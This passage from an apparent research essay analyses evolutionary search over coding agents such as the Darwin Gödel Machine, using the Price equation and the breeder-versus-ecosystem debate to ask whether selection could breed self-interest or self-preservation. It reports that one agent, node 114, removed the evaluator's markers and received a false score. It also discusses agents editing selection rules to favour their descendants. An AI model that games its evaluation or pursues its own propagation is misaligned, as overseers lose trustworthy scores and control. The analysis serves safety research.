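| Parent | Trait value | Number of offspring | Trait value in the offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 3 | 1, 1, 1 |
| L | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| M | 0 | 0 | – |
| N | 0 | 0 | – |

The average trait value is 0.25 in the parents and 1 in the offspring. The average number of offspring is 1, so the two terms on the right add up to the change of 0.75:

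- For selection, multiply each parent's trait value by its number of offspring and take the average, which gives 3/4. Subtracting the product of the two averages, 0.25 × 1, leaves 0.5.
- For introduction, only L's child differs from its parent. It gains 1, and averaging that gain over the four parents gives 0.25.

Two-thirds of the increase came from K having more offspring, and one-third came from the edit that gave L's child a memory file.

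The equation normally compares one generation with the next, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive also keeps the parents. The archive would now hold eight agents, five with the trait, so the trait's average would be 0.625. Counting each parent as one of its own successors gives 0.25 for selection and 0.125 for introduction, half the earlier values. New traits therefore spread more slowly through an archive that never removes old agents.

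A large selection term doesn't show that the trait caused the extra offspring. Suppose K solved 50% of its tasks, L solved 30%, and M and N solved 20% each, and the search gave each agent one child for every 10 percentage points above 20. Each agent's score would then fully determine its number of offspring. The memory file might have raised K's score, or it might have been a useless addition to an agent that scored well for other reasons. Biologists call the second possibility hitchhiking.

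The same distinction applies to node 114, the agent that removed the markers. Its parent wrote the markers and node 114 didn't, so the change was introduced when node 114 was created. Selection would have contributed only if node 114 then had more offspring than other agents, which the published account doesn't establish.

Search over agents differs from search over programs mainly in what determines an edit's effect. In FunSearch, the effect depends on the prompt text and a model that all lineages share. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, it also depends on the parent's tools and workflow, which selection can change.

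### How survival could come to matter

Boudry argues in *What Does AI Want?* that a gene has interests, in a sense that involves no mind, because its effects help determine how common it will be in later generations. A language model in use has no such self-interest, since deceiving someone doesn't help it propagate. He quotes the AI researcher Eric Drexler, who says that machine learning selects parameters, architectures and training procedures, "not whole systems facing survival pressures."

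That description fits ordinary training better than it fits the Darwin Gödel Machine. The search selects whole scaffolds, and an agent's behavior in its tests determines how likely it is to have successors. If node 114 was eligible as a parent, its false score would have made it more likely to be selected. Boudry finds no such link between misleading results and propagation in language models in use.

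The search also discards agents that can't edit code, so the ability to reproduce is a condition of entry to the archive. Offspring are limited too. A run creates only 80 agents, so every place that goes to one lineage is unavailable to the rest. (M2N2 goes further by making models that solve the same question share the credit for it.)

The selection rule's penalty for working children applies only to the parent, so a lineage can still increase its total weight by producing good children. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. A working child with the same score cuts the parent's weight to 0.25 but has a weight of 0.5 itself, for a total of 0.75. The total exceeds the parent's original weight as long as the child solves more than about 39% of its tasks. The rule therefore indirectly selects for skill at producing good children.

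The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges agents by their descendants. Wang and colleagues define a broader measure, global metaproductivity, which values an agent by how much developing it would improve the final result of the entire search, including any benefit to other lineages. They considered this too hard to estimate, so they count only an agent's own clade, and an agent would get no credit for helping other lineages. Hendrycks's argument that altruists tend to lose depends on a similar feature of natural selection.

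An agent that could edit the selection rule could favour its own descendants more directly. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues write that a fully self-referential system should in principle be able to modify every part of itself, including parent selection and evaluation. Their meta agent already receives the location of past results and the number of iterations left, which is some of the information it would need to plan for its descendants. No example of an agent favouring its descendants was reported from the small experiment with editable selection.

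A later system could also modify its own weights. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper proposes doing this through agents that rewrite their own training scripts. Selection could then act on the model's dispositions as well as on the scaffold.

### Breeders and their animals

The Darwin Gödel Machine, as published, never deletes an agent from its archive, and an archived agent runs only when the system tests it or draws it as a parent. Animals that avoid predators probably leave more young, but an agent that tries to survive stays in the archive no longer than one that doesn't, so selection can't favour self-preservation. FunSearch does delete programs when it resets its islands, but those programs can't do anything to prevent it.

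Another objection is that people decide what counts as success. *Self-Concern Across Scales* makes this point about evolutionary algorithms in general, since their designers choose how to score fitness. Boudry and Friederich compare such selection to domestication. Human Progress calls an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. Dog breeders used that control to select against aggression towards people, so competition to reproduce made dogs less dangerous.

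Boudry's *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* applies the same term to evolutionary searches over prompts and models, because people set the benchmarks and control reproduction at each stage. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits that description. Its agents produce their own offspring, but farm animals also do this while people control their breeding. Moving from AlphaEvolve to the Darwin Gödel Machine is therefore more like moving from a manufactured product to a bred animal than from a bred animal to a wild one.

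Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that domestication doesn't guarantee a safe result. They distinguish "breeder" settings, where people control selection, from "ecosystem" settings, where nobody does. Even a breeder, they argue, can judge a complex AI system only by its behaviour, and behavioural tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders also selected visible traits for thousands of years without knowing any genetics.

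The comparison with dogs is less reassuring for coding agents than he suggests. A dog can't alter the breeder's records, but node 114 removed the markers that its evaluator relied on. This is a good reason to expect false scores from a breeder-style search, but it is weaker evidence of self-interest, because the edit could have had an ordinary purpose.

The two sides disagree more about when the danger will arrive than about what would cause it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, in its account of the paper by Müller and colleagues, says that agentic AI may soon produce systems that meet every criterion for Darwinian evolution. The paper's abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, recommends controls on replication and selection pressures that work against deception. Boudry thinks the danger is further off, but supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.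 In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a fixed program controls when each agent runs and which ones reproduce, so the agents do not replicate on their own.

Selection also can't make the models themselves more self-protective, because their weights are frozen. Any self-protective tendency would have to come from an agent's prompts, tools, memory or control flow, where researchers could at least read the edit that introduced it.

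Lineages are also short. The winning SWE-bench lineage had six edits, whereas Boudry suggests that evolution in the wild could give AI systems an instinct for self-preservation after millions of rounds of selection. The run produced about six agents a day, and no search described here comes close to the hundreds or thousands of self-modifications an hour that Hendrycks imagines.

Short lineages make it unlikely that selection would build self-interest gradually, but this objection is weaker than it would be in biology. Random mutation has to build a complex behaviour from many small steps, each of which selection must preserve. A language model trained on many descriptions of people and machines protecting themselves could write a complete version of such a behaviour in one edit, and selection would then only have to spread it.

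The case against survival-linked selection is stronger for the published Darwin Gödel Machine, because its agents compete for offspring but can't improve their chances by avoiding deletion or changing the selection rule. Hendrycks, however, is mainly concerned with a market in which companies copy whichever agents succeed and gradually stop supervising them. An archive with a fixed benchmark lacks that commercial pressure, so it provides little evidence for or against his prediction.

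### What would count as selected self-interest

In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't easily use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem settings without measurable thresholds. In an archive-based search, researchers could measure whether agents with a given trait leave more descendants than agents without it that have the same benchmark score. If they do, selection for benchmark performance can't explain the difference.

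Charles Ofria's self-copying programs evolved to stop copying themselves during his tests. This let them spread against his wishes, because they did not appear to copy any faster in the tests. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents, these programs copied themselves and risked removal.

A candidate can also leave more descendants than others with the same score for benign reasons. FunSearch gives shorter programs more offspring because its designers wrote that preference into the selection rule. An agent can leave more descendants because it is better at editing, a skill that its benchmark score predicts only weakly. A useless trait can also spread because it is inherited along with a useful one.

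A suitable experiment would take 40 agents with similar scores and add the trait to 20 of them at random, so that it couldn't spread just because it occurred alongside other useful traits. The search would then run as usual. Suppose 140 of the next 200 agents descended from the carriers and 60 from the others. If the carriers' children worked more often or scored higher, better editing could explain the gap. If the children were no better and the same gap appeared in repeated runs, researchers would look for another route, such as an edited selection rule that favoured relatives. Finding that a trait had arisen during a search and spread by such a route would be good evidence of selected self-interest.

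Polyglot would be the cheaper benchmark for this. Zhang and colleagues estimate that testing an agent on 60 Polyglot tasks costs about $5 with o3-mini, a small fraction of the cost on SWE-bench. Testing 200 agents would cost about $1,000, plus the cost of the edits.

In the published Darwin Gödel Machine, selection depends only on an agent's score and its number of working children. A trait that improved neither could not give the agents that have it more offspring unless an agent tampered with the records. But it could still become more common among those offspring by influencing which parts of the scaffold a parent keeps.

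Researchers could test for this by adding a meaningless comment and the trait in question, neither of which affects the score. Suppose the comment survived in 60 of 100 children and the trait in 95. The trait would then have an advantage that didn't come from giving its carriers more offspring, and this advantage would appear in the second term of the Price equation. Some genes in animals similarly reach more than the usual half of a carrier's offspring without making the carrier healthier.

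Repeating this test with the first agent making every edit would show whether the trait's survival depends on self-modification. If the trait still survived in about 95 of 100 children, its text alone would be enough to influence an editor, as a comment in an ordinary program might. If it survived in only about 60, its advantage would depend on its carriers editing themselves, which no program in FunSearch or AlphaEvolve can do.
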